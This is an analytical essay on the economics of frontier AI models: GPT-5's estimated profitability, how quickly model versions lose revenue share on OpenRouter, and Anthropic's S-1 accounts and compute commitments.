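Amodei's figures are only illustrations, and no developer publishes accounts for a single model, so an outsider has to estimate them. The outsider first fixes the period in which the model was on sale as the company's best, then counts the revenue from that period, subtracts the cost of serving customers, decides which development costs to count against the model, and compares those costs with the revenue left over. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for GPT-5 in January 2026. On March 6 they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs after hearing from people familiar with the matter. The figures below are the revised ones.

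They start the selling period on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and end it on December 11, when it released GPT-5.2. Treating GPT-5.2 as a replacement rather than an update is a judgement. Despite its name, it had more recent knowledge than GPT-5 and apparently a new architecture, so it may have had a different base model.

OpenAI's revenue is known only for the whole company, so Sevilla and colleagues count everything it sold in those four months, including access to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew steadily between those points, it averaged nearly $1.5 billion a month over the four months, for a total of about $6 billion. This overstates GPT-5's contribution, because many subscribers would presumably have kept paying for a few months even if OpenAI had released nothing new.

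To estimate the cost of serving customers, they start with the reported 33% gross margin for 2025, which implies the $8.8 billion in inference costs mentioned above. They assume inference costs rose and fell with revenue, assign $4.1 billion to GPT-5's four months, and add $0.2 billion for networking and other equipment. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a margin of around 30% (90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%).

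Between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference served people who paid nothing. Excluding the cost of serving them would put the gross margin at about 60%, but the company would then have to count that cost as a marketing expense. This would make the product look more profitable without leaving OpenAI any more money for research.

Other running costs take up most of what remains. Sevilla and colleagues estimate $1.2 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for administration, which brings OpenAI close to breaking even before any R&D. Their median estimate of the operating margin is –5%, with an interval from –30% to 10%. For the staff figure, they assume that 40% of staff costs went to running products and 60% to research, the same split as OpenAI's compute. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, but they leave this out because it divides the proceeds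 between two companies and has little bearing on what a model costs to run.

They compare R&D with gross profit, reasoning that marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue. That choice also favours GPT-5, because if they used operating profit, there would be none to set against the R&D.

To decide how much R&D spending to charge to GPT-5, they first estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025: $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data, and the rest on offices and other computing. They then assume that work on GPT-5 began when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on April 16, and charge GPT-5 with all R&D spending from then until launch. They put that at 35% of the year's total, or about $5 billion.

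The 35% looks slightly high. If R&D spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.3 over the year, as they assume, the period from April 16 to August 7 accounts for about 29% of it, or $4.3 billion. But the $15 billion total was too low. The audited figure, published three months after their revision, was $19.18 billion, and 29% of that is $5.5 billion. The two corrections roughly cancel, so $5 billion is still a reasonable estimate.

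GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40% of the R&D charge in its four months. A better margin would not have covered the full charge. Gross profit would have been $2.7 billion at a 45% margin, the top of the interval, and about $3.7 billion even at 60%, with free users left out.

GPT-5 would have earned back its cost with more time. At $0.5 billion a month, it needed ten months to earn $5 billion, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Sevilla and colleagues blame competition for the early replacement, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

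Sevilla and colleagues also extended the period to include GPT-5.2. OpenAI made about another $2 billion in gross profit in the three months after that model's release, which brought the total to about $4 billion. But if GPT-5.2 took at least two more months of R&D, the combined development cost rises to more than $7 billion. They thought three more months of sales might close the gap. At the $700 million a month OpenAI was making by February, it would take a little over four.

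### From the final run to the whole research budget

The R&D charge is the weakest part of the estimate, because April 16 is an arbitrary starting date. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the charge should also include the cost of earlier reasoning models, such as o1, or of failed experiments. The table compares GPT-5's gross profit of about $2 billion with four possible R&D charges.

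| Development cost charged to GPT-5 | Amount | Gross profit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | probably under $0.35 billion | more than 5 |
| R&D compute, April 16 to launch | about $2.8 billion | 0.7 |
| All R&D, April 16 to launch | about $5 billion | 0.4 |
| All R&D, January 1 to launch | about $7.5 billion | 0.3 |

The first amount is a rough ceiling, taken from the mid-range estimate for GPT-4.5's larger run. The real cost may have been much lower. Epoch AI used round numbers to illustrate the savings from reinforcement learning, and in them the cheaper run cost $22 million. GPT-5's gross profit would cover that about 90 times.

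GPT-5 was either a great success or a clear loss, depending on whether its costs include only its own training or also the work that made the training possible. Counting only the final run is hard to defend, because OpenAI's experiments made that run so cheap.

Final runs are a small part of R&D compute elsewhere too. Denain and Wu put their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their R&D compute when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over the year studied, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu worked out the chip-hours for each final run from its training compute and priced them at the same range of hourly rents they used for GPT-4.5. Because the spending comes before the release, they compared each company's R&D compute with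 the models it released about a quarter later.

These shares are rough estimates. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. OpenAI's share depends on how one reads an accounting entry. Documents shown to investors listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total was $7 billion and final runs made up about 7% of it.

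The ratio is useful because the final run is often the only cost that outsiders can estimate. On these figures, R&D compute costs between four and ten times as much as final runs. Staff, data and other expenses raise the total by a further factor of about 1.8 at OpenAI in 2025. To compare a model's full cost with its lifetime earnings, analysts should therefore multiply the estimated cost of one final run by roughly 8 to 19.

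Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, made the comparison for ten model versions whose weights the developers keep private. They divided each developer's total revenue among its versions according to their sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. At an assumed margin of 60%, a version's lifetime revenue ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of its final run, with a median of 2.6.

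A typical version earned back the cost of its final training run, but some fell far short. The margin is twice what Sevilla and colleagues found at OpenAI, and at 30% the median ratio would be 1.3. The individual ratios could be very inaccurate, because most of the training costs are low-confidence estimates and OpenRouter's customers switch models more readily than most.

Including the rest of the research spending changes the answer again. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the versions they released that year. If each version carried a proportionate share of that spending, the median version would have earned back about a quarter of that share. But when returns vary by a factor of 280, one or two big successes can pay for several failures, so the relevant comparison is between total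 earnings and total cost. Ten versions are too few to estimate that with any confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also work out how fast a version has to be selling at launch. Let R be its annualized revenue four weeks after release and C its development cost. A version recovers its cost if

margin × M × R ≥ C

where M is the number of years of revenue at the starting rate R that the version earns over its whole life. Customers move to newer versions so quickly that M is only about 0.53 to 0.65, even when the market as a whole is growing roughly three- to fourfold a year. With a 60% margin, R therefore has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times C.

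To earn back a final run of $500 million, a model needs annualized revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion within a month of launch, which a leading developer can manage. Earning back the $5 billion of R&D charged to GPT-5 takes $13 billion to $15.5 billion, or about twice that at a 30% margin. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was only a little over $12 billion in July 2025.

### Research that also serves later models

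Both groups of researchers decline to conclude that OpenAI wasted its money, because research for one model also helps with the next. Developers reuse data, training methods and whole base models, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses value about a fifth as fast as a single version does. They conclude that the investment shouldn't be judged by a single version. Sevilla and colleagues add that even a model that loses money can attract customers and help a company raise funds for a more profitable successor.

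GPT-5 would break even if OpenAI treated 60% of the $5 billion as an investment in later models. But by the same reasoning, OpenAI would have to charge GPT-5 for part of the research done before April 2025, including the work on o1. Passing costs forward only helps because research budgets are growing, so the costs charged to each model for earlier research are smaller than the costs it passes to later models.

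The size of this benefit depends on the delay between doing research and using it in a model. If that delay were always a year, GPT-5 would be charged for research from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI was spending less than half as much. The charge would fall from $5 billion to $2.2 billion, still slightly more than GPT-5's gross profit. GPT-5 would break even if the average delay were about thirteen months.

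That is a long average, since the final run and most of the post-training happen shortly before release, but it isn't absurd. OpenAI released its first reasoning model eleven months before GPT-5, and some of its pretraining research reportedly took two years to reach a product. The most generous treatment of research costs therefore brings GPT-5 close to breaking even, while most others leave it with a substantial loss.

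Comparing whole years avoids dividing research spending between models. According to ProPakistani, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which leaves about $5.6 billion. Dividing that by the $7.81 billion spent on R&D in 2024 gives an m of about 0.7, while k was about 2.5. This m is below both what Amodei claims for individual models and what a company needs for an annual profit. The true m may be even lower, because the accounts probably record some of the cost of inference for free users under sales and marketing, which came to $5.73 billion. On the other hand, the 2024 research will also help OpenAI earn money after 2025, which this calculation leaves out.

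Anthropic's figures for 2026 look very different. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its bill for compute and infrastructure by about $14.4 billion, and it had spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. That makes m at least 3.5, even though the 2026 bill includes the compute for developing new models. The comparison leaves out research staff and data, but if those doubled the 2025 cost, m would still be nearly 2. The comparison also credits 2025 research with some revenue that came from work done in 2026.

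Amodei's claim that models pay for themselves therefore seems to hold for Anthropic in 2026, although it did not hold for OpenAI a year earlier. Anthropic is also close to passing the harder test, which requires m to exceed k. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% for the third quarter, although Rijo reports an unadjusted operating loss of about $0.6 billion for that quarter.

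## Measuring how fast a model loses its revenue

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, too short a time to earn back its share of research costs. To judge whether that was bad luck or normal, an investor needs to know how quickly customers usually leave a model.

Economic depreciation is the rate at which an asset loses its power to earn. A trained model depreciates entirely through obsolescence. Its weights don't change, so it answers a question as well two years after release as it did on the first day, but it loses value when some buyers leave for a rival that offers something better at a similar price.

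### Weekly sales of 358 versions

The most detailed measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated December 2, 2026. They studied sales on OpenRouter, where a buyer can switch models by changing one setting. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes. The researchers recovered past token counts mostly from 437 archived web pages and multiplied them by list prices to get weekly revenue. They also placed each model version on a single capability scale, using test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

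A version here is one fixed set of weights sold under one name and price, so an upgrade counts as a new version even if it keeps the family name. A version belongs to the frontier if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of all versions on sale that week. Of the 176 versions with a recorded launch and at least 26 weeks of data, 62 passed this fairly loose test.

The decline in each version's share of all paid revenue on OpenRouter was measured from the fourth week after launch, because buyers need time to adopt a new model. From then, the median frontier version lost half its share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and about 96% in a year.

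The central estimate of the decay rate is 3.2 log points a year. A log point is a change of one in the natural logarithm, so a fall of 3.2 leaves e^(−3.2), or about 4%, of the original share. Different ways of measuring the decline give estimates from 2.4 to 3.6, or annual losses of 91% to 97%. The 2.4 estimate is probably too low because it excludes versions that developers withdrew within a year.

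In a sample of 277 applications, the loss came from each application replacing one version with another, rather than from old applications shrinking while new ones grew.

A version stays on sale long after it has earned most of its revenue, so its time on sale is a poor measure of how fast it loses that revenue. Developers typically serve a version for 16 months and announce its retirement after about 11. By then, the median version has only 2.5% of its peak share and has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. Server depreciation is an even worse measure, because large technology companies write off their servers over five or six years, about a tenth as fast as versions lose value.

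### Who takes the lost sales

Zhang and colleagues find that rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, and the developer's own newer versions took 10–14%.

Rival releases come too often for them to establish this by looking at what happened after each one. The four leading versions they examined each faced 48 to 74 comparable rival releases, more than one every two weeks. A version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the rare four-week windows without one. They instead worked out which versions gained the share that others lost. They used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed as a baseline, and assumed that the appeal of these versions in themselves was no longer changing.

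Their method also assumes that a new version takes customers from all existing versions in proportion to their sales, regardless of which company makes them. When they allowed for customers who prefer to stay with one developer, the share of the loss due to a model's own successors rose to 36%, with a plausible range of 15% to 62%. Rivals still accounted for 79%. The two figures total more than 100% because another term in the calculation offsets some of the loss.

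Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues also used OpenRouter data in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took demand from older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately taking demand from other models. Fradkin's earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), also found that some releases bring in new users while others replace existing models.

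Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the Sonnet pattern. It held more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although comparable rival models also came out in those weeks. The four-fifths figure is an average and could be quite wrong for a particular company. Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, even as newer versions of its models replaced older ones.

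Price cuts caused almost none of the lost revenue, because developers rarely changed the prices of existing versions. An ageing version therefore loses revenue mostly because its sales volume falls. The price of a given level of capability still fell by 71% a year, because new versions offered more for the money.

### A formula for the decay

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard model of how buyers choose. Each buyer weighs capability and price, but needs differ, so buyers don't all choose the same version. With prices held fixed, version i has the share

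sᵢ = e^(θkᵢ) / Σ e^(θkₘ)

Here k is capability, measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and the sum covers version i and every alternative. Buyers' sensitivity to capability is θ, which the study estimates at 2.74, so a version one standard deviation more capable than another sells about 15 times as much (e^2.74) at the same price.

Now suppose version i stays as it is while all its alternatives improve by g_A standard deviations a year. Its share then decays at the rate

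δ = θ(1 − sᵢ)g_A

A model's share decays at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability (θ), times the part of the market that the alternatives hold (1 − sᵢ), times the growth of rivals' capability (g_A). Capability at the frontier grew by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version held 1.6% of sales, so the predicted decay is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points a year. This is close to the 2.56 from the calculation of who gained the lost share, which uses neither θ nor g_A.

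The formula also implies that a developer with 27% of the market would lose share at a rate of 2.07 log points a year if it stopped releasing models. Its share would halve in four months and fall by 87% in a year. That supports Dwarkesh Patel's objection that a developer can't skip the next model, though his guess of two profitable months looks too short for these buyers.

A better test is whether the formula can predict how decay differs between kinds of work. The study estimated θ separately for twelve uses, based on the versions buyers chose each week, and then compared the predicted decay with each version's actual decay.

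| Use | Share of classified tokens | Measured decay (log points a week) | Predicted decay | Time to lose half the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 0.081 | 0.059 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 0.049 | 0.042 | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 0.024 | 0.038 | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | 0.000 | 0.032 | no measured decline |

The predictions are very good on average, but individual predictions are much less accurate. Across the twelve uses, measured decay was 0.96 times predicted decay, and 1.03 times for versions released after the period used to estimate θ. Versions used for programming lost share about 40% faster than predicted, and those used for role-play about 40% more slowly.

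Older models probably lose programming use so quickly because a coding agent fails when its model fails, which gives buyers a strong reason to move to a better one. In translation, the average frontier version kept gaining share for most of its first year, rising from 1.6% in its second month to 3.0% about a year after launch. Versions more than a year old still handled 12% of translation tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens.

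Developers gain little from this durability, though. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 translation users chose the least capable models of any group and paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. These users stay longer partly because they have little use for the improvements that developers spend so much on.

### From share to lifetime revenue

When total revenue is growing, a model's revenue falls more slowly than its share, if it falls at all. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year brought in only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew much faster than the companies that supply it. If its revenue had grown at the same rate as OpenAI's total revenue, about 3-fold a year, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 78%. At Anthropic's rate,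 about 4.5-fold a year, it would have fallen by 67%.

Lifetime revenue depends on both rates. If a version starts with annualized revenue R₀, its share decays at rate δ and the market grows at rate g, then its annualized revenue after t years is R₀e^(−(δ−g)t). Adding this up over the version's whole life gives

lifetime revenue = R₀ / (δ − g)

provided that δ is greater than g. With δ at 3.2 and no market growth, the result is 1/3.2, or 0.31 years of initial revenue. A version that starts at $10 billion a year would bring in about $3.1 billion in total. The table compares the formula with the more detailed calculation by Zhang and colleagues.

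| Market growth, g | Growth factor per year | Lifetime revenue from the formula | Detailed calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 years of R₀ | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 2.53 | 12.5 | 1.49 | 1.20 |

The detailed calculation follows the median version's actual path and discounts future revenue by 10% a year. It also includes the first weeks after launch, which the formula leaves out, and this probably explains most of the difference in the first three rows. The formula's result in the last row is too high. Growth nearly cancels decay there, so two fifths of the revenue would arrive after 16 months, when developers have usually withdrawn the version.

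Zhang and colleagues also estimated lifetime revenue more directly, dividing up developers' reported revenue as they did in their comparison with training costs. For 52 versions followed from launch, median lifetime revenue was 0.41 years of initial revenue, and the middle half ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. This median is about what their calculation gives with no market growth, even though the developers were growing quickly. For a quick estimate, 0.4 is a sensible starting value, but a strong or weak model can easily differ from it by a factor of two.

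GPT-5 provides a rough check on the 0.41 multiple. OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $12 billion just before the launch, and 0.41 times that is about $5 billion. Epoch AI's researchers counted about $6 billion of revenue in GPT-5's four months. Both figures credit GPT-5 with everything OpenAI sold, so their agreement only suggests that the multiple is reasonable and that GPT-5's short life was normal.

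### What a developer keeps

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into later models loses only 39% to 50% of its value each year (0.5 to 0.7 log points).

In 47 cases, a developer's own release moved it up sharply that month relative to the average of the five leading developers. The average lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. These cases give an imprecise decay estimate of 0.74 log points a year, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42. A stricter definition of a sharp rise gives 0.47, with an interval that includes zero.

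This also measures how fast a lead in capability decays, which may differ from how fast revenue decays. Developers' revenue gains from these jumps did not measurably decline within a year, though that estimate is imprecise too. It seems safe to conclude that carried-over capability lasts much longer than a version, but not that it lasts exactly five times as long.

If revenue from carried-over capability decayed at 0.5 to 0.7 a year with no market growth, the formula would give a total of 1.4 to 2.0 years of initial revenue, compared with 0.31 years for a version. In a market that more than doubles each year, the formula no longer applies because the growth rate g is greater than the decay rate δ, so this revenue would keep rising for as long as the growth lasted.

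How much a developer's spending adds to its stock of useful models therefore depends heavily on what the developer buys. If spending grows at rate h and the asset decays at rate δ, the share of spending that adds to the stock is h/(h + δ), and the rest replaces lost value. OpenAI's research compute spending grew by 0.73 log points in 2025. If all of it went into model versions, 19% added to the stock. If half went into capability that later models could use, the share was 36%. No developer discloses this split, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

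### Subscriptions and large contracts

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put it at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers are mostly app developers, whom Demirer and colleagues describe as disproportionately young and startup-oriented. Its data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and contracts that large companies negotiate directly with model developers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates apply to revenue that rivals can readily compete for.

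Consumer products probably replace versions at least as fast, because companies such as OpenAI usually change the default model for everyone when they release a new one. But subscribers keep paying the same company.

Large customers switch models more slowly because they have to test a new version on their own work before relying on it. When they do switch, they mostly stay with the same provider. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

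That loyalty does not fully protect a company, because new spending can go elsewhere. According to the same paper, OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. OpenAI lost share at about 0.3 log points a year even though it was releasing new models throughout. That is roughly a tenth of the rate for a single version on OpenRouter.

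Individual versions probably decay quickly in consumer products, as they do on OpenRouter, and more slowly under large contracts. The finding that rivals take four fifths of the loss probably does not apply to either. The 3.2 rate is reasonable for sales to app developers who switch freely. For subscriptions and contracts, it is better to track the company's total revenue, because the version rate would greatly overstate how much revenue the company loses.

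### Seven weeks at the top

Capability scores also show how quickly models fall behind, and they don't depend on OpenRouter's customers. Epoch AI counted how long each model had the highest score on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. The 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

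Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, even one well within the margin of error. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. The first rival to pass GPT-5 was Gemini 3 Pro, after 103 days. Later revisions to the scores can also reverse a change of leader. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160, but Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points.

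Companies also lead for longer than their models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months without a break.

A model that loses first place can still keep most of its revenue share. At a decay of 3.2 log points a year, a version still has 65% of its initial share after seven weeks, the median time in first place. Many buyers weren't using the best model to begin with. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 the most capable model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, while about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. The seven-week median is good evidence that competition has become much closer since GPT-4, but it underestimates how long a model can earn money.

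## Judging whether companies can recover their spending

Many customers who leave one model move to another from the same developer, so the whole company's accounts are a better guide than any single model's to whether the developer recovers its spending. The most detailed company accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, added third-quarter results on November 2, and amended it again on November 10.

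### Why an $80.7 billion loss used almost no cash

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as compute and staff. The net result also includes gains and losses on the company's financing, which were very large in that half.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts into shares currently worth $1 billion, and the company's value then triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Another $8.8 billion came from revaluing agreements to sell such notes. Adding the half-year's operating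 loss of $0.7 billion gives $81.9 billion, and about $1.1 billion of other income, presumably mostly interest, accounts for the difference between that sum and the total loss.

The loss reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, because lenders end up with shares worth far more than they lent. But it is unrelated to whether selling access to models is profitable. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice. If so, charges on this scale are unlikely to recur.

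Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives several other results for the same six months.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | –$80.7 billion | nothing |
| Operating result | –$0.7 billion | gains and losses on financing |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion | the same, plus pay in shares and some other charges |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9 billion | expenses that used no cash, and purchases of equipment |
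| Free cash flow | +$3.45 billion | expenses that used no cash |

The operating result is the best of these measures for judging returns because it counts pay in shares as a cost. Such pay uses no cash, but the owners still bear the cost, and a company that stopped offering it would have to pay its researchers some other way. Cash flow is more useful for judging whether the company can pay its bills.

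Anthropic's compute costs have fallen sharply relative to its revenue. It spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure then rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. That 10-cent rise is larger than the second-quarter profit, which was about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. Even so, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter without the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

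It is harder to tell how much of the compute bill went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research. Those add up to $12.1 billion, about a third more than the $8.945 billion total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research figure probably includes staff and other costs. The $2.4 billion would imply a gross margin of 85%, but that margin shouldn't be relied on until the two totals can be reconciled.

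Anthropic's free cash flow benefits from renting its compute. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the half-year, but Tully reports that it now plans to buy some chips of its own. If a company pays $10 billion for chips and writes them off over five years, its cash falls by $10 billion at once, but its operating costs rise by only $2 billion a year. So as Anthropic buys more equipment, its operating result could look healthy while its cash runs down.

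### What the commitments include

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) used a draft from September. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the most recent figure, $900.9 billion. New contracts explain some of the difference, but most of the reports also count different things.

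| Version of the filing | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | at least $518 billion | six partners over roughly a decade |
| October draft | up to $750 billion | cloud contracts, chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| October 26 | at least $475 billion | cloud contracts only |
| October 26 | $630 billion | seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
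| October 26 | about $800 billion | cloud contracts and chip leases with all named partners |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | all purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | the same, updated |

Parekh itemises the October draft, Kahn gives the total for cloud contracts, and Tully gives the total for seven contracts. The largest item in the October 26 filing is about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) warns that the September total also covers a different period from the November ones. Even the latest total may be incomplete, because Sean found a further $125–150 billion of Google computing capacity for 2028 to 2031 that Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. Including it would take the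 total past $1 trillion.

The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. It has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036, and it must pay the difference if it uses less. It has also promised Microsoft $44.9 billion by June 2033, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The agreement it signed with SpaceX in May 2026 binds it least. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but the notice period commits Anthropic to less than $4 billion. Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

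The dates of the payments matter more than the total when judging whether a company can recover its spending. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. The remaining $449.3 billion falls almost entirely between 2031 and 2045, at an average of $30 billion a year.

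### How much revenue Anthropic needs

Compute took 48% of revenue in the second quarter, when Anthropic made a small operating profit, so half of revenue is a reasonable limit for what it can afford. If revenue starts at an annual rate of R₀ and is multiplied by G each year, total revenue over T years is R₀(G^T − 1)/ln G. To keep commitments of B within half of revenue, Anthropic therefore needs

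R₀ = 2B · ln G / (G^T − 1)

Here B is $451.6 billion and T is 4.25 years, from October 2026 to December 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $68 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue growth | Starting annual revenue needed | Revenue needed in 2030 | Share of revenue taken by commitments if it starts at $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $127 billion | $295 billion | 94% |
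| 50% | $80 billion | $367 billion | 59% |
| 100% | $35 billion | $477 billion | 26% |

At 25% annual revenue growth, Anthropic would be in serious trouble, because its commitments would leave only 6% of revenue for staff and other costs. At 100%, it could pay easily and would almost certainly want to buy more compute. Commitments would stay at exactly half of revenue if revenue grew about 59% a year from $68 billion, reaching about $390 billion in 2030.

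Anthropic's finances are tightest over the next 12 months. With 59% growth, it would have about $86 billion in revenue and owe 82% of it. If other costs stayed at 43% of revenue, as in the second quarter, it would be short by about $22 billion. It can cover that shortfall, since at the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Its stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

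These results cover only contracts Anthropic has already signed. If it adds $200 billion of payments before the end of 2030, the required growth rate rises from 59% to about 81% a year.

### OpenAI, the cloud companies and the same dollar

OpenAI has not published a filing like Anthropic's, and Parekh expects OpenAI to list in 2027. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and total spending of about $34 billion, so it spent about $2.60 for each dollar it earned. Anthropic spent at least $2.70 per dollar that year, based on the operating loss of more than $8 billion and revenue of $4.6 billion that Almazora reports.

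OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute costs relative to revenue seem to have diverged in 2026. In August, Epoch AI estimated their combined annualized revenue at $105 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $68 billion leaves about $37 billion for OpenAI, which has an estimated compute budget of $50 billion for the year. On those figures, OpenAI spends about $1.35 on compute per dollar of revenue, more than twice as much as Anthropic. The comparison is crude because it subtracts a figure from Anthropic's accounts from an outside estimate for both companies, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

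Combining the accounts of the cloud companies and the developers counts many dollars twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $58 of that for compute, the two companies together report $158 of revenue, although only $100 came from outside. Future payments overlap in the same way. Amazon's cloud division reported a backlog (contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned) of about $578 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's $110 billion is 19% of that backlog and also part of Anthropic's $900.9 billion.

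Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of debt for buying Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion of loans for building data centres, both to supply Anthropic. The lenders expect to be repaid from Anthropic's lease payments, so adding together the loans, the construction costs and the leases would count the same equipment three times.

To test whether the industry as a whole recovers its spending, an analyst should count equipment and buildings once, at purchase, and count only revenue from final customers. The large cloud companies' spending of nearly $700 billion in 2026 comes to about $140 billion a year when written off over five years. Running the equipment adds about $17 billion a year, if the ratio of running costs to construction costs matches that of Epoch AI's typical data centre. To cover one year's construction, the industry therefore needs about $157 billion a year from final customers,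 excluding researchers' pay and profit.

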